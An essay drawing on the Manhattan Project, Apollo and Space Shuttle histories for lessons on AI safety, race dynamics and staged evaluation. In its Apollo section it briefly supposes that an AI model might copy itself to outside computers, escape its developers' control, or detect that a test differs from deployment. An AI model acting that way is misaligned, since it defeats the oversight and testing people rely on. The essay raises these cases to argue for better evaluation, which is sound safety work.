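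According to official counts in *WWII Atomic Bomb Project Had More Than 1,500 “Leaks”* (Federation of American Scientists, 2014), agents handled more than 1,500 cases in which classified information reached unauthorised people, and about 100 cases of suspected espionage. Catching so many leaks made officials overconfident, although it was poor evidence that they had caught the important ones. The project's internal history, written in 1944, concluded that prompt action had stopped any substantial amount of information from getting out (Aftergood, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*, 2014).

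Secrecy sometimes gave information away. Soviet scientists noticed that prominent physicists had stopped publishing in journals, and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb. In August 1945 the first edition of Smyth's history mentioned the "poisoning" that had shut down the Hanford reactor. Officials removed the sentence from the next edition, but Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line, noticed the omission, and realised that the poisoning problem was important.

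### Safety work left until the end

Ord concludes from the Manhattan Project's experience with spies that AI developers have to work on safety and control while they make AI more capable, rather than waiting until just before it reaches general intelligence, as some people have suggested. He expects that even a developer with security as good as Los Alamos's would lose its key ideas to rivals within about two months to two years of each breakthrough. With rivals that close behind, a leader that had put off safety work would have almost no time to do it.

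His leak times fit the record fairly well. Soviet intelligence had a summary of the MAUD report two months after the committee finished it, and learned of plutonium about two years after American chemists isolated it. But the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, four years after the United States, even though historians often estimate that spying saved it one to two years. Britain fits the argument even less well. Its scientists had worked at Los Alamos and legitimately knew many of the secrets, yet it did not test a bomb until 1952. Rivals who know how to build a bomb can remain years behind if they lack uranium and factories.

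The gap was smaller once the Soviet Union had the industry. The United States set off its first fusion bomb in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a device that used some fusion in 1953, although its first true fusion bomb came in 1955. Long-range missiles followed in 1959 and 1960. Ord's argument therefore applies best when a rival already has the means of production, which for AI are mostly computer chips and the electricity to run them. If several developers have similar data centres, a stolen idea could erase a lead quickly. Stolen weights would be worse because they are the finished model, whereas Fuchs's documents were only instructions and the Soviet Union still had to build the plants.

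Even a developer with a long lead would have trouble planning around it. Some Americans estimated that the Soviet Union would need about ten years to build a bomb. A company that meant to spend the last six months of a one-year lead on safety would have to know that it had a year, and resist using the time to get further ahead. So Ord's advice is sound even where his prediction about rivals is too pessimistic. Even with early safety research, developers would still need time at the end, because some tests are possible only on the finished system.

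### A rival that had dropped out

American fear of a German bomb peaked in mid-1942. That June, Arthur Compton, the head of the Chicago laboratory, wrote that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they could be expected to drop atomic bombs in 1943. *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?* (Wellerstein, 2015) explains that Compton had no intelligence about the German programme. He assumed that German physicists were as capable as his own and had started earlier. His fear seems to have been genuine, but it also supported his case for a larger American effort.

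At about the same time, German leaders chose not to attempt a full bomb programme. They expected it to take too long to affect the war and to use labour and materials needed elsewhere. They also thought it very unlikely that anyone else would succeed. German physicists continued modest reactor research. FAS (1994) credits them with quietly playing down the bomb to keep it from Hitler. Historians dispute that, and the practical obstacles are enough to explain the decision.

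By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German work was not leading to a bomb. British agents could follow the movements of Werner Heisenberg, Germany's leading physicist, too easily for a man working on a secret weapon, and they saw no sign of large factories. In January 1944 Groves agreed that a German bomb was unlikely, but he would not treat the matter as settled while any doubt remained. A bomb programme needed plants on the scale of Oak Ridge, so the failure to find any was fairly strong evidence, though Groves had reason to be cautious because agents can miss things.

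Secretary of War Henry Stimson told a few members of Congress in February 1944 that the country was probably in a race with Germany. By June he spoke of the race in the past tense. In November Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientists following Allied troops into Europe, concluded from captured documents and laboratories that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Germany surrendered in May 1945. Work at Los Alamos continued, and in August the United States dropped two bombs on Japan, which had never had a serious bomb programme.

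Officials had another reason to continue, because they hoped the bomb would end the war with Japan without an invasion. But the project had begun as protection against a German bomb, and its target was now a country that had none. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw wartime science, had told Roosevelt in 1943 that the emphasis of the work would shift if Japan became the target. The money already spent also created pressure. According to Szilard, James Byrnes, soon to become secretary of state, said Congress would want to know what it had got for two billion dollars.

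### The scientists who objected

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British delegation, is usually described as the only scientist who left Los Alamos because Germany had no bomb. He heard the news in late 1944 and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls why others stayed. Many wanted to see whether the theory was right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives in Japan, and others feared for their careers. Most, in his view, were content to let other people decide how to use their work.

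Rotblat may not have left entirely by choice. Wellerstein reports an argument by Rotblat's biographer, Andrew Brown, that the British partly pushed him out. They were in a dispute with the Americans over French scientists on the project, and it suited them to remove anyone who was not British from their delegation. His departure could not start a debate because the intelligence chief at Los Alamos ordered him not to discuss his reasons. The official explanation was that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

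In June 1945 seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory, chaired by the physicist James Franck, wrote a report on the bomb's political consequences. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) warned that a surprise attack on Japan would set off an arms race and could ruin the chances of international control. It recommended demonstrating the bomb first. Oppenheimer, Compton, Lawrence and Fermi, advising the government, considered possible demonstrations and reluctantly concluded that none would make Japan surrender. In July Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused clearly stated terms. The petition went through Byrnes, who opposed it, and never reached Truman.

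The scientists were right about the arms race, but they wrote when the bomb was nearly finished and the government barely needed them. They would have had much more influence in 1942. By then, Roosevelt had decided to leave policy to a small political committee, and Bush had told the scientists not to discuss it. Ord calls this a large mistake, because some of the best thinking about nuclear policy came from the scientists. He suggests the government should have asked for their advice while making clear that it might not follow their recommendations.

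### The missile gap and mistaken races

In 2022 Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risk, connected this history to a later episode. In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental missile and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. A US government panel then warned of a "missile gap" in what became known as the Gaither Report. American intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred such missiles by about 1960, enough to destroy most of the American bomber force on the ground, so the United States rushed to build its own. In 1961 a new estimate found that the Soviet Union had four, compared with about forty in the United States.

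Belfield argues that in both cases able and well-meaning people joined a race that their opponent was not running. He thinks the main effect was that dangerous weapons arrived sooner, perhaps by a decade for the bomb and about five years for the missiles. He fears that AI researchers could make the same mistake by backing a government sprint to AGI because they believe China has one under way. He advises them to check that the race is real, to be wary when officials say the evidence is secret, and to remember that such a programme cannot succeed without them.

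One reply is that this is hindsight. In 1939 German chemists had just discovered fission, Germany had first-rate physicists, and nobody outside could see what they were doing. A Nazi monopoly on the bomb would have been so terrible that even a modest chance of it justified a large effort. Belfield largely accepts this, and calls the scientists "arguably right" to start, given what they knew. It is harder to explain why the project went on unchanged as the evidence came in. A 1 in 5 chance of a German bomb in 1942 would have been a strong reason to build one, but if the chance had fallen to 1 in 500 by the end of 1944, the project needed some other justification.

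Critics also object that Belfield chose two cases that fit his argument. States sometimes underestimate their rivals, as American officials did when they misjudged how soon the Soviet Union would have a bomb. He answers that he meant to warn about mistaken races, not to claim that they are the more common error. His estimate of a decade is also speculative. Physicists everywhere knew about fission by 1939, and the British had shown that a bomb was practical before the Americans committed to building one.

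There is some evidence, however, that the American effort helped to create a race. According to Ord, the Soviet Union expanded its programme in 1942, after its spies reported that other countries were working on the bomb, and again after Hiroshima proved that the bomb would work. A state that starts an AI sprint against an imagined rival could likewise prompt other states to compete.

AI differs from both cases because several companies are openly competing to build AGI. But a government considering a sprint still needs to know whether a particular state is making a comparable effort, and how close it is. Belfield suggests watching computing capacity, government spending and whether leading researchers stop publishing. Large data centres are hard to hide, so a big programme should be easier to detect than the quality of its ideas. A government could also decide at the start what evidence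 would make it reconsider, and give that evidence to someone who does not run the project. In 1944 the intelligence about Germany went to Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project and had strong reasons to continue it.

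## Apollo: testing under a deadline

In 1961 President Kennedy committed the United States to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him home before the decade ended. NASA, the US space agency, could rehearse most of the journey first, an advantage the Manhattan Project's physicists lacked. But every rehearsal used up a rocket and took months, and many put a crew at risk. NASA's managers argued for years about how many rehearsals they could skip.

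NASA skipped steps and redefined milestones to protect the Apollo schedule. *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* claims that it did neither, and holds up its choices as a model for testing frontier AI. NASA's reasons for doing both are more useful to AI developers than this tidier account.

### Seven kinds of mission

Apollo's three-stage Saturn V rocket carried a command module for the crew, a service module with the main engine and supplies, and a lunar module in which two astronauts would land. In September 1967, planners in Houston proposed seven types of mission, lettered A to G, according to *Chariots for Apollo* (Brooks, Grimwood and Swenson, 1979).

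| Type | Purpose | Flights |
|---|---|---|
| A | Saturn V and re-entry tests, no crew | Apollo 4 (November 1967), Apollo 6 (April 1968) |
| B | Lunar module, no crew | Apollo 5 (January 1968) |
| C | Command and service modules with a crew, low Earth orbit | Apollo 7 (October 1968) |
| D | Lunar module added, low Earth orbit | Apollo 9 (March 1969) |
| E | All modules, high Earth orbit | None |
| F | All modules, lunar orbit | Apollo 10 (May 1969) |
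| G | Landing | Apollo 11 (July 1969) |

Apollo 8, which went to lunar orbit in December 1968 without a lunar module, was not in the plan at all.

In *What Made Apollo a Success?*, George Low, NASA's spacecraft manager, explained how NASA decided how much each flight should add. Each flight had to make enough progress to justify risking a crew, without demanding more than people could learn and practise in the time available. After Apollo 9, managers considered going straight to a landing but decided the step was too big, because nobody had yet flown the lunar module near the Moon or tried to bring two spacecraft together there. Apollo 10 therefore rehearsed everything except the landing.

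Before each flight, review boards examined the rocket, spacecraft, launch site and control network. Engineers also had to resolve every anomaly from the previous flight, usually in about six weeks. Apollo 10 met all its objectives and still produced 38 anomalies. In one, the temperature of a fuel cell, which supplied electricity, began to swing up and down. The swings did no harm, but until engineers knew the cause, they could not be sure that later swings would stay small. They reproduced the fault on the ground, showed that the swings had a limit, and wrote a procedure for stopping them.

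Most testing took place on the ground. Technicians shook and heated components that were otherwise ready to install. About 5 per cent failed the vibration tests and 10 per cent failed the heat tests. Low thought that without these tests NASA might still have been waiting for its first landing.

Flight controllers also decided in advance what to do when equipment failed. If the radar used to reunite the two spacecraft failed before they separated, they would stay docked. If it failed afterwards, the mission would continue, because the crew would have to rejoin the other spacecraft without radar anyway and stopping would not reduce that risk. Controllers practised such cases until they could respond within seconds.

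### The Apollo 1 fire

On 27 January 1967, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee climbed into a command module in Florida to rehearse a countdown. The rocket held no fuel, and NASA had not classed the test as hazardous. Technicians sealed the cabin and filled it with pure oxygen at slightly above normal air pressure, more than three times the pressure planned for space. Many materials that burn slowly in air burn fiercely in these conditions, and the cabin contained a lot of nylon and foam.

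At 6:31 that evening one of the crew reported a fire. The inner hatch opened inwards, so the rising pressure held it shut, and it had no explosive release. Technicians outside took five and a half minutes to get through the hatches and cover. By then toxic gases had killed all three men.

NASA had received warnings. In 1965 its engineers had compared pure oxygen with a two-gas mixture and judged oxygen safer, simpler and lighter, but most of their studies considered fires in space. In September 1966 Hilliard Paige of General Electric warned Joseph Shea, then the spacecraft manager, about fires on the ground. Three weeks before the accident, a NASA medical director complained that hazardous materials were harder to eliminate from Apollo than from earlier spacecraft. Thomas Baron, an inspector at North American, the command module's builder, had compiled a long list of poor workmanship. The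 company dismissed him in January 1967, but some of its officials later told Congress that about half his charges were well grounded.

Nobody acted on these warnings, partly because astronauts had been flying in pure oxygen for six years without a fire. George Mueller, who headed NASA's crewed flights, admitted afterwards that the agency had concentrated on preventing sparks and done too little to stop a fire from spreading.

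NASA investigated itself, and reporters doubted that the inquiry would be impartial, but its findings were harsh. The board listed vulnerable wiring and plumbing, combustible materials throughout the cabin and inadequate means of escape, though it never identified the spark. North American conceded that it and NASA had mostly tested materials one at a time and had not fully considered how everything in the cabin would burn together.

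Engineers tested more than 500 materials, replaced the nylon cloth, and designed a hatch that opened outwards in five seconds. *Race with the Decade* describes their tests of a mixture of 60 per cent oxygen and 40 per cent nitrogen for use on the launch pad. Low replaced Shea and set up a board to control changes to the spacecraft, since even a small change could invalidate earlier tests. By July 1969 the board had considered 1,697 changes and rejected 356.

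Apollo 7 carried the next crew on 11 October 1968, more than twenty months after the fire. Only crewed flights stopped in that time, although *What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* describes a halt to the whole programme. The Saturn V first flew nine months after the fire. Brooks and colleagues note that the accident allowed work on the lunar module, the rocket and the computers to catch up. The pause made the spacecraft much safer and delayed NASA by less than twenty months, because much of the other equipment was not ready either. An AI company that held back a finished product while its rivals went on selling theirs could lose much more.

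The essay also credits Apollo with independent verification, but the evidence for that is mixed. Before Apollo 8, the quality laboratory at NASA's rocket centre asked for extra weeks to recheck the Saturn V and found many small mistakes. However, Low both made the final decisions on his change board and was responsible for having the spacecraft ready on time. After the fire, NASA hired Boeing to monitor the other contractors, although Boeing built the rocket's first stage.

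### Flying every stage at once

Wernher von Braun led Marshall, the rocket centre in Alabama, and his engineers liked to test rockets in small steps. They planned to launch the first Saturn V with a working first stage and dummy upper stages, and to add working stages on later flights. According to a veteran's account in *Apollo Expeditions to the Moon*, they had learned the hard way to make only one major change between flights. If several new things flew together and the rocket failed, the cause would be harder to find.

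*Revised Manned Space Flight Schedule* (Mueller, 1963) called for the first Saturn V to fly with all three stages working and a spacecraft on top. Mueller wanted a crew on the third flight instead of the seventh. Money was short, and he saw no other way to meet the deadline. Most of von Braun's senior staff opposed this "all-up" testing at first.

Mueller also had a technical case for all-up testing. A flight with dummy upper stages uses up a rocket without testing the real stages. The US Air Force had already used this approach on its missiles, though these were much simpler than the Saturn V. Ground tests could also replace some of the flights that all-up testing eliminated. Before launch, each first-stage engine ran on a test stand for an average of 650 seconds, more than four times as long as it would burn in flight.

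Apollo 4, the first flight of the Saturn V, went almost perfectly in November 1967. Von Braun admitted afterwards he had not thought this possible on the first attempt.

Apollo 6, in April 1968, went badly. The rocket shook lengthwise about five times a second because its engines pulsed at close to the structure's natural frequency. Later, a fuel line broke in one of the second stage's five engines. Part of the command to shut that engine down went to a healthy engine, so both stopped. Finally, the third stage failed to restart in orbit, which on a lunar mission would have kept the crew from heading for the Moon.

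The broken fuel lines had passed their ground tests. They contained flexible sections wrapped in metal braid, and liquid hydrogen flowing through them was cold enough to liquefy the surrounding air. The liquid air collected under the braid and damped the vibration. There is no air in space, so the lines shook until they broke. When engineers tested eight lines in a vacuum chamber, all eight failed within 100 seconds.

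NASA had intended to put a crew on the third Saturn V if Apollo 6 succeeded. It did not, but NASA flew a crew on the third rocket anyway, after managers accepted ground tests of the repairs in place of another uncrewed flight. They had a reasonable argument, because engineers knew why each part had failed and could show that the repairs worked. But after a failed test, they had changed the condition for flying a crew, and Apollo 6 had just shown that the rocket could have serious faults even after a nearly perfect flight.

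### Apollo 8 goes to the Moon early

In August 1968 it became clear that the first lunar module meant for a crew would not be ready that year. Low proposed sending the command and service modules to lunar orbit without it. According to *Chariots for Apollo*, he told colleagues that a December flight might be the only way to meet the deadline. They kept the plan secret under the name "Sam's Budget Exercise". James Webb, NASA's administrator, was shocked but allowed preparations on condition that the public heard only about an Earth-orbital flight until Apollo 7 had flown.

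The managers also expected to learn things from the flight that they could not learn in Earth orbit. Uncrewed probes had shown that navigation around the Moon was harder to calculate than expected, and NASA needed experience of communications and temperature control far from Earth. Robert Gilruth, the director in Houston, called the flight the lowest-risk of all the Apollo plans. He seems to have meant the risk to the programme as a whole, since later crews would benefit from what NASA learned on Apollo 8.

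Von Braun argued that once NASA had put a crew on the rocket, it did not matter how far they went. That was roughly true of the rocket, but a crew in low Earth orbit could be home within hours. The return from lunar orbit took more than two days and could begin only if the service module's single engine fired. *Chariots for Apollo* reports that the engine failed 4 times in 3,200 test firings, all in earlier versions.

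In November Mueller asked the contractors' executives for their views. Walter Burke of McDonnell Douglas preferred a loop around the Moon without entering orbit, because the spacecraft had carried a crew only once. William Bergen of North American agreed that lunar orbit was riskier, but thought repeating Apollo 7 would be a risk with no gain. Almost everyone else supported lunar orbit. NASA's acting administrator, Thomas Paine, approved it on 11 November, after Apollo 7 had succeeded.

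Apollo 8 went very well, but its crew had taken a risk that became obvious only in April 1970, when an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13. Those astronauts survived by using their lunar module as a lifeboat. Apollo 8 had no lunar module, so the same explosion on the way to the Moon would have killed its crew.

### Estimates that NASA stopped making

NASA set a goal of 90 per cent for the chance that a landing mission would succeed and 99.9 per cent for the chance that the crew would survive. Engineers divided the first goal into targets for each part of the rocket and spacecraft. If the mission needs every part and failures are independent, the chance of success is the product of the parts' reliabilities:

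0.907 × 0.916 × 0.941 × 0.992 × 0.964 × 0.987 ≈ 0.74

NASA's *Apollo Reliability and Quality Assurance Program Quarterly Status Report* (1965) lists these contractors' figures for the three rocket stages, the rocket's guidance unit, the command and service modules, and the lunar module. It gives a combined figure of 0.73 and a crew survival probability of 0.96, which means a 1 in 25 chance of losing the crew. Both figures were targets rather than forecasts, so NASA would have missed its goals even if every contractor had met its target.

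A more famous estimate put the chance of success below 5 per cent. Jones writes in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that NASA's administrator feared the numbers "could do irreparable harm" and ended the calculations. The figure's origin is uncertain. One edition of NASA's guide to risk assessment introduces the story with "Legend has it", and another says only that early estimates were "disappointingly low (and suspect)".

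Managers had good reason to distrust such numbers. Nobody had failure rates for parts that had never flown, and small errors in the estimates for many parts become a large error when the estimates are multiplied. NASA instead used methods that list each way a part can fail and the consequences. Engineers can use these methods to find what to fix, but not to estimate how dangerous the whole mission is.

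The flights give a rough check on these estimates. NASA attempted seven landings and achieved six. If each attempt had a 5 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least six landings would have been about one in ten million. With a 73 per cent chance, it would have been about 40 per cent. The record is much weaker evidence about crew safety. Nine crews flew to the Moon and all returned, but even with a 1 in 25 chance of losing each crew, that would happen 69 per cent of the time (0.96^9). The managers were right to doubt the lowest estimate, but Apollo's success does not show that the risk was close to their goal.

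### The Soviet programme

In April 1967, three months after the Apollo 1 fire, the Soviet Union launched Vladimir Komarov in Soyuz 1, even though the earlier uncrewed tests of the new Soyuz spacecraft had all gone wrong. The craft was hard to control, its parachute lines tangled on the way down, and the impact killed him.

That launch supports the essay's view that the programme was in too much of a hurry. The essay also says the Soviets did not stop after their failures, but after Soyuz 1 they flew no crews for eighteen months, almost as long a gap as NASA's. They used the time to redesign the parachute system and fly Soyuz without crews.

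The Soviet Moon rocket, the N1, failed on all four of its launches between 1969 and 1972. Like the Saturn V, it flew with all its stages live from the first launch. But Soviet engineers had no test stand for its complete 30-engine first stage, so they never fired it on the ground. This made all-up testing far riskier for them, because problems that NASA could find on a stand appeared only in flight.

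Poor testing was partly a result of other problems. The Soviet government did not commit to a Moon landing until 1964, three years after Kennedy, and spent much less than the United States. Its chief designer, Sergei Korolev, quarrelled with the country's leading maker of rocket engines over fuel and had to get engines from a firm with little experience of rockets. Korolev died in January 1966. Better testing might have saved the N1, but it would have needed time and money the programme lacked, and the Soviet Union could still have lost the race.

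### What staged approval would need for AI

*What the Apollo programme teaches us about AI evaluation* proposes that AI developers meet defined safety criteria at each level of capability before moving to the next. An independent body could stop them, and outside evaluators would have at least sixty working days to examine a model. Apollo's history supports setting criteria in advance, but it is weaker evidence for independent control, because the managers who approved its flights also had to meet the deadline.

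NASA's engineers often had only about six weeks between flights, but they had to resolve each anomaly before the next launch. Giving AI developers time between releases would not achieve the same thing without a similar rule. Such a rule would require a developer to reproduce any serious misbehaviour and either find its cause or show that the misbehaviour has a limit, as engineers did with the fuel cell. This would be hard because developers often cannot trace a model's behaviour to anything specific in its weights.

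Each stage would also have to reveal the dangers of the next one while developers could still recover from mistakes. A company might first let its own staff use a model on a closed network, then give access to a small group of customers, and only later let the model act on the open internet. These stages should expose many ordinary mistakes and some kinds of misuse.

They would work less well for misalignment. A model that cannot reach the internet cannot copy itself to an outside computer, so its good behaviour on a closed network is weak evidence of what it would do with access. Similarly, the Apollo 6 fuel lines passed their tests because the test conditions removed the danger. Once engineers suspected this, they could test the lines in a vacuum and watch them break. Evaluators can make a test more realistic, but a model may still detect a difference they missed.

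AI developers also have to decide how large a step to take between one model and the next. NASA could rehearse the landing by sending Apollo 10 to within about 15 kilometres of the lunar surface and back, because it knew where the surface was. AI developers do not know which model will be the first that could escape their control, so they cannot plan a last rehearsal just before it. But they can train models in smaller steps and test them during training, which would make a dangerous ability less likely to appear all at once.

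## The Space Shuttle: how known faults came to be accepted

NASA's Apollo engineers had to explain every anomaly before the next launch. But NASA kept launching the Space Shuttle with faults its engineers had known about for years. One of these faults destroyed Challenger in 1986, and another destroyed Columbia in 2003.

### Damage in the booster joints

Two solid-fuel rockets, called boosters, gave the Shuttle most of its thrust at launch. Morton Thiokol built them in segments, which workers stacked in Florida. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments, and putty kept hot gas away from the rings. If the first ring leaked, the second was meant to hold.

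Engineers found a flaw in the shuttle's booster joints in 1977, according to the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. When they filled a booster case with water at high pressure, the joint opened slightly, although Thiokol, the manufacturer, had calculated that it would close. An open joint could leave the second of its two rubber rings too loose to seal. Engineers at Marshall, NASA's rocket centre, wanted a redesign, but Thiokol considered the joint adequate, and NASA settled for larger rings and thicker shims.

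On the second flight, in November 1981, hot gas eroded one of the first rings to a depth of 1.3 millimetres. Neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected gas to reach the rings, yet nobody raised the damage at the next flight's readiness review. In December 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the second ring might not work once the joint opened, and they moved the joint to the category for parts whose failure alone could kill the crew. NASA could fly such a part only with a waiver, and officials signed one in March 1983, a week before the next launch. Some of them still believed the second ring would work in nearly every case.

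After a flight in February 1984 damaged two more rings, Thiokol calculated that gas could remove at most 2.3 millimetres of rubber. In a laboratory test, a ring with 2.4 millimetres missing still sealed. Managers treated the difference as a safety margin and continued the flights.

Officials later claimed a "safety factor of three", because the erosion had gone only a third as deep as a ring could stand. Feynman, in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, called this a strange use of the term. He gave the example of a bridge built to hold three times its expected load. If the expected load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the design has failed and there is no safety factor. He also distrusted the erosion calculation, because it relied on a curve fitted to scattered measurements, some of them twice as high as the curve.

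The leak check before each flight made the erosion worse. Technicians pumped air between the rings, but at low pressure the putty could hold the air back and hide a bad ring, so NASA raised the pressure in stages. The stronger test blew holes in the putty, and during launch these holes let jets of hot gas through to the rings. In the joints at the boosters' nozzles, the share of flights with damage rose from 12 to 56 and then to 88 per cent as the pressure increased. NASA and Thiokol knew about this side effect but accepted it because a weaker test risked letting the shuttle fly with a ring that did not seal at all.

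In April 1985 the first of two sealing rings in a nozzle joint never sealed. Gas eroded it by 4.3 millimetres, nearly twice the supposed maximum, and damaged the second ring as well. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, imposed a "launch constraint", then waived it for six flights in a row. That July the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers that they could lose a flight. In August a detailed briefing on the erosion at NASA headquarters concluded that it was safe to keep flying while work on a solution continued. In December Thiokol proposed closing the problem in NASA's tracking system, although nobody had fixed it. The engineer Brian Russell told the Commission that he had recommended this "because I was asked to do it".

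### The night before the launch

On 27 January 1986 forecasters expected about 26°F (−3°C) at launch time the next morning. The coldest launch so far had been at 53°F (12°C), and on that flight soot had got past the first ring in two segment joints. Thiokol's engineers feared that cold rubber would spring back too slowly to fill the joint as it opened. In bench tests, a ring had stayed in contact with the metal at 100°F, but at 75°F it had lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had not regained contact after ten minutes.

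That evening, on a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's head of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. The Commission reconstructed the argument that followed. Someone pointed out that soot had also got past a ring on a flight at 75°F. Boisjoly answered that the cold flight had been much worse, but could not quantify the danger. Mulloy objected that Thiokol was inventing a new launch rule the night before a launch, and that NASA might have to wait until April to satisfy it. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said the recommendation appalled him, but that he would not launch against the contractor's advice.

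Thiokol's staff left the call for half an hour. Boisjoly and a colleague, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they saw that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the senior manager present, then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, decided to recommend the launch.

Lund later explained that Thiokol had always had to show Marshall that the boosters were ready to fly. That night he and his colleagues were trying to prove that the boosters would fail, and they could not. This change in the burden of proof probably decided the outcome, since the evidence was too weak to prove either case.

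It would have looked stronger if the managers had compared all the flights. They considered the temperatures only of flights with damaged rings, which ranged from 53°F to 75°F without an obvious pattern. The Commission added the undamaged flights. All four launches at 63°F or below had damage in the segment joints, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. One of those twenty should not count, because its boosters sank before anyone could inspect them. That leaves 23 flights, seven of them with damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest would be among the seven is about 1 in 250:

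(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) / (23 × 22 × 21 × 20) ≈ 0.004

This slightly overstates the evidence, because the Commission chose the cutoff between warm and cold after seeing the results. But the bench test supported the same conclusion, and a delay would have done little harm.

Mulloy and his superior at Marshall, Stanley Reinartz, treated the dispute as settled at their own level. The officials above them who approved the launch never heard of it. The next morning, with the joints at about 31°F, a seal in the right booster failed. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people on board.

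### Vaughan's explanation

*Theorizing disaster* (Vaughan, 2004) describes how NASA's own records changed the sociologist Diane Vaughan's mind about the accident. She began studying it because she thought it was a case of misconduct, in which managers under pressure to keep to the schedule knowingly broke safety rules and took the risk. She calls such behaviour "amoral calculation".

Vaughan found that a launch constraint at NASA required an extra review, and that a waiver was the signed record of an approved exception, whereas the Commission's members had taken Mulloy's waivers as a way of ignoring a rule. The phrase "acceptable risk", which had astonished Feynman, appeared in the paperwork for every part of the Shuttle because NASA's procedures required engineers to judge the remaining risks. Engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had themselves written the analyses used to approve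 earlier flights.

Diane Vaughan found the same sequence repeated over many launches. Engineers saw damage and treated it as a possible danger. They analysed it and decided that the risk was acceptable, and the Shuttle flew again. The safe flight became a precedent, so similar damage caused less concern the next time. Vaughan called this gradual process the normalisation of deviance.

Vaughan gives three causes, and thinks none would have been enough alone. First, precedents built up a shared belief that erosion was tolerable. Second, engineers and managers both saw compromises between safety, cost and schedule as a normal part of their work. Third, doubts disappeared as information moved up the organisation, because day-long arguments at the lowest review were cut to two pages and ten minutes at the top one. She calls this "structural secrecy", because the doubts were lost without anyone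 having to hide them.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If managers had knowingly broken the rules, NASA could have replaced them and enforced the rules. If Vaughan is right, new managers who followed the same procedures would have come to accept the same faults, and an auditor checking for signatures would have found nothing wrong.

Her case is strong on the waivers but weaker elsewhere. The Commission correctly quotes Leon Ray, a Marshall engineer, as calling "no change" unacceptable in 1977, but she accuses it of misquoting him as calling the joint design itself unacceptable. The Commission also cites a 1979 memo, drafted by Ray, that called Thiokol's defence of the design "completely unacceptable". And it found that Marshall broke at least one rule by not reporting the launch constraint to the next level of management. The two accounts are close on the main point, because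 the Commission also concluded that NASA accepted growing risks after getting away with them before.

When Vaughan sent her manuscript to the people she had interviewed, only Boisjoly objected to her interpretation. "You make us sound like puppets," he told her. He had a point, because Reinartz could have told his superiors about the dispute that night and chose not to.

### Foam strikes and Columbia

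Insulating foam covered the Shuttle's large fuel tank. NASA's original requirements did not allow debris to hit the orbiter, the winged craft that carried the crew, but pieces of foam damaged it from the first flight on. Technicians repaired the damage after each landing, and over the years engineers came to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers did not class the strike as an anomaly that engineers had to resolve before the next flight, and the Shuttle flew again the following month.

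On 16 January 2003, foam struck Columbia's left wing 82 seconds after launch. Some engineers wanted military satellites to photograph the wing, but managers turned them down. As in 1986, the engineers had to show that the Shuttle was in danger, which they could not do without pictures. The foam had made a hole in the front edge of the wing. On 1 February, hot gas entered through it during the return to Earth, and Columbia broke up, killing its crew of seven.

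The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that the accident resulted from the Shuttle programme's history and management rather than from chance. *Columbia Report Faults NASA Culture, Government Oversight* quotes the board as writing that NASA's culture "had as much to do with this accident as the foam". The board listed years of tight budgets and schedule pressure among the organisational causes. NASA was trying to finish the core of the International Space Station by February 2004, which left little time to ground the Shuttle over foam. The board also blamed NASA for treating the Shuttle as a proven vehicle in regular service when it was still experimental. It pointed to the US Navy's submarines as a better model.

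Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*, so the board's diagnosis is not independent support for her theory. The Columbia accident itself is better evidence. NASA had redesigned the booster joints and reorganised its safety staff after Challenger, and most of the managers had changed, yet NASA accepted another known fault in much the same way.

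### What 24 safe flights could show

Feynman found that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. If the managers were right, NASA could have launched a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one. The managers had not calculated their figure from experience. One NASA document argued that because the Shuttle carried people, its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". A safety officer who counted earlier solid-fuel rockets found 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought that with great care a mature design might fail slightly less than once in 100 flights.

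The Shuttle's 24 safe flights before Challenger could hardly settle the disagreement. The table assumes that the risk was the same on every flight.

| True risk per flight | Chance of 24 safe flights in a row | Chance of two or more losses in 135 flights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 62% | 75% |
| 1 in 100 | 79% | 39% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 98% | 0.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.98% | about 1 in a million |

If someone in 1981 had thought the engineers and the managers equally likely to be right, 24 safe flights should have moved the odds only from 50–50 to 56–44 in the managers' favour. Rejecting the engineers' figure with 95 per cent confidence would have required about 300 flights without a loss.

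The Shuttle retired in 2011 after 135 flights and two losses, or one loss per 67.5 flights. That record rules out the managers' estimate but confirms the engineers' figure only roughly, because two losses are consistent with any constant risk between roughly 1 in 20 and 1 in 500, and the real risk changed as NASA altered the vehicle.

Before Challenger, damaged O-rings gave NASA better evidence of the risk than its record of successful flights. Losses would be rare even at a risk of 1 in 100 per flight, but the segment joints showed damage on 7 of the 23 flights whose boosters engineers could inspect. Recording those flights only as successes would discard most of the information from them.

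### Uneventful AI releases

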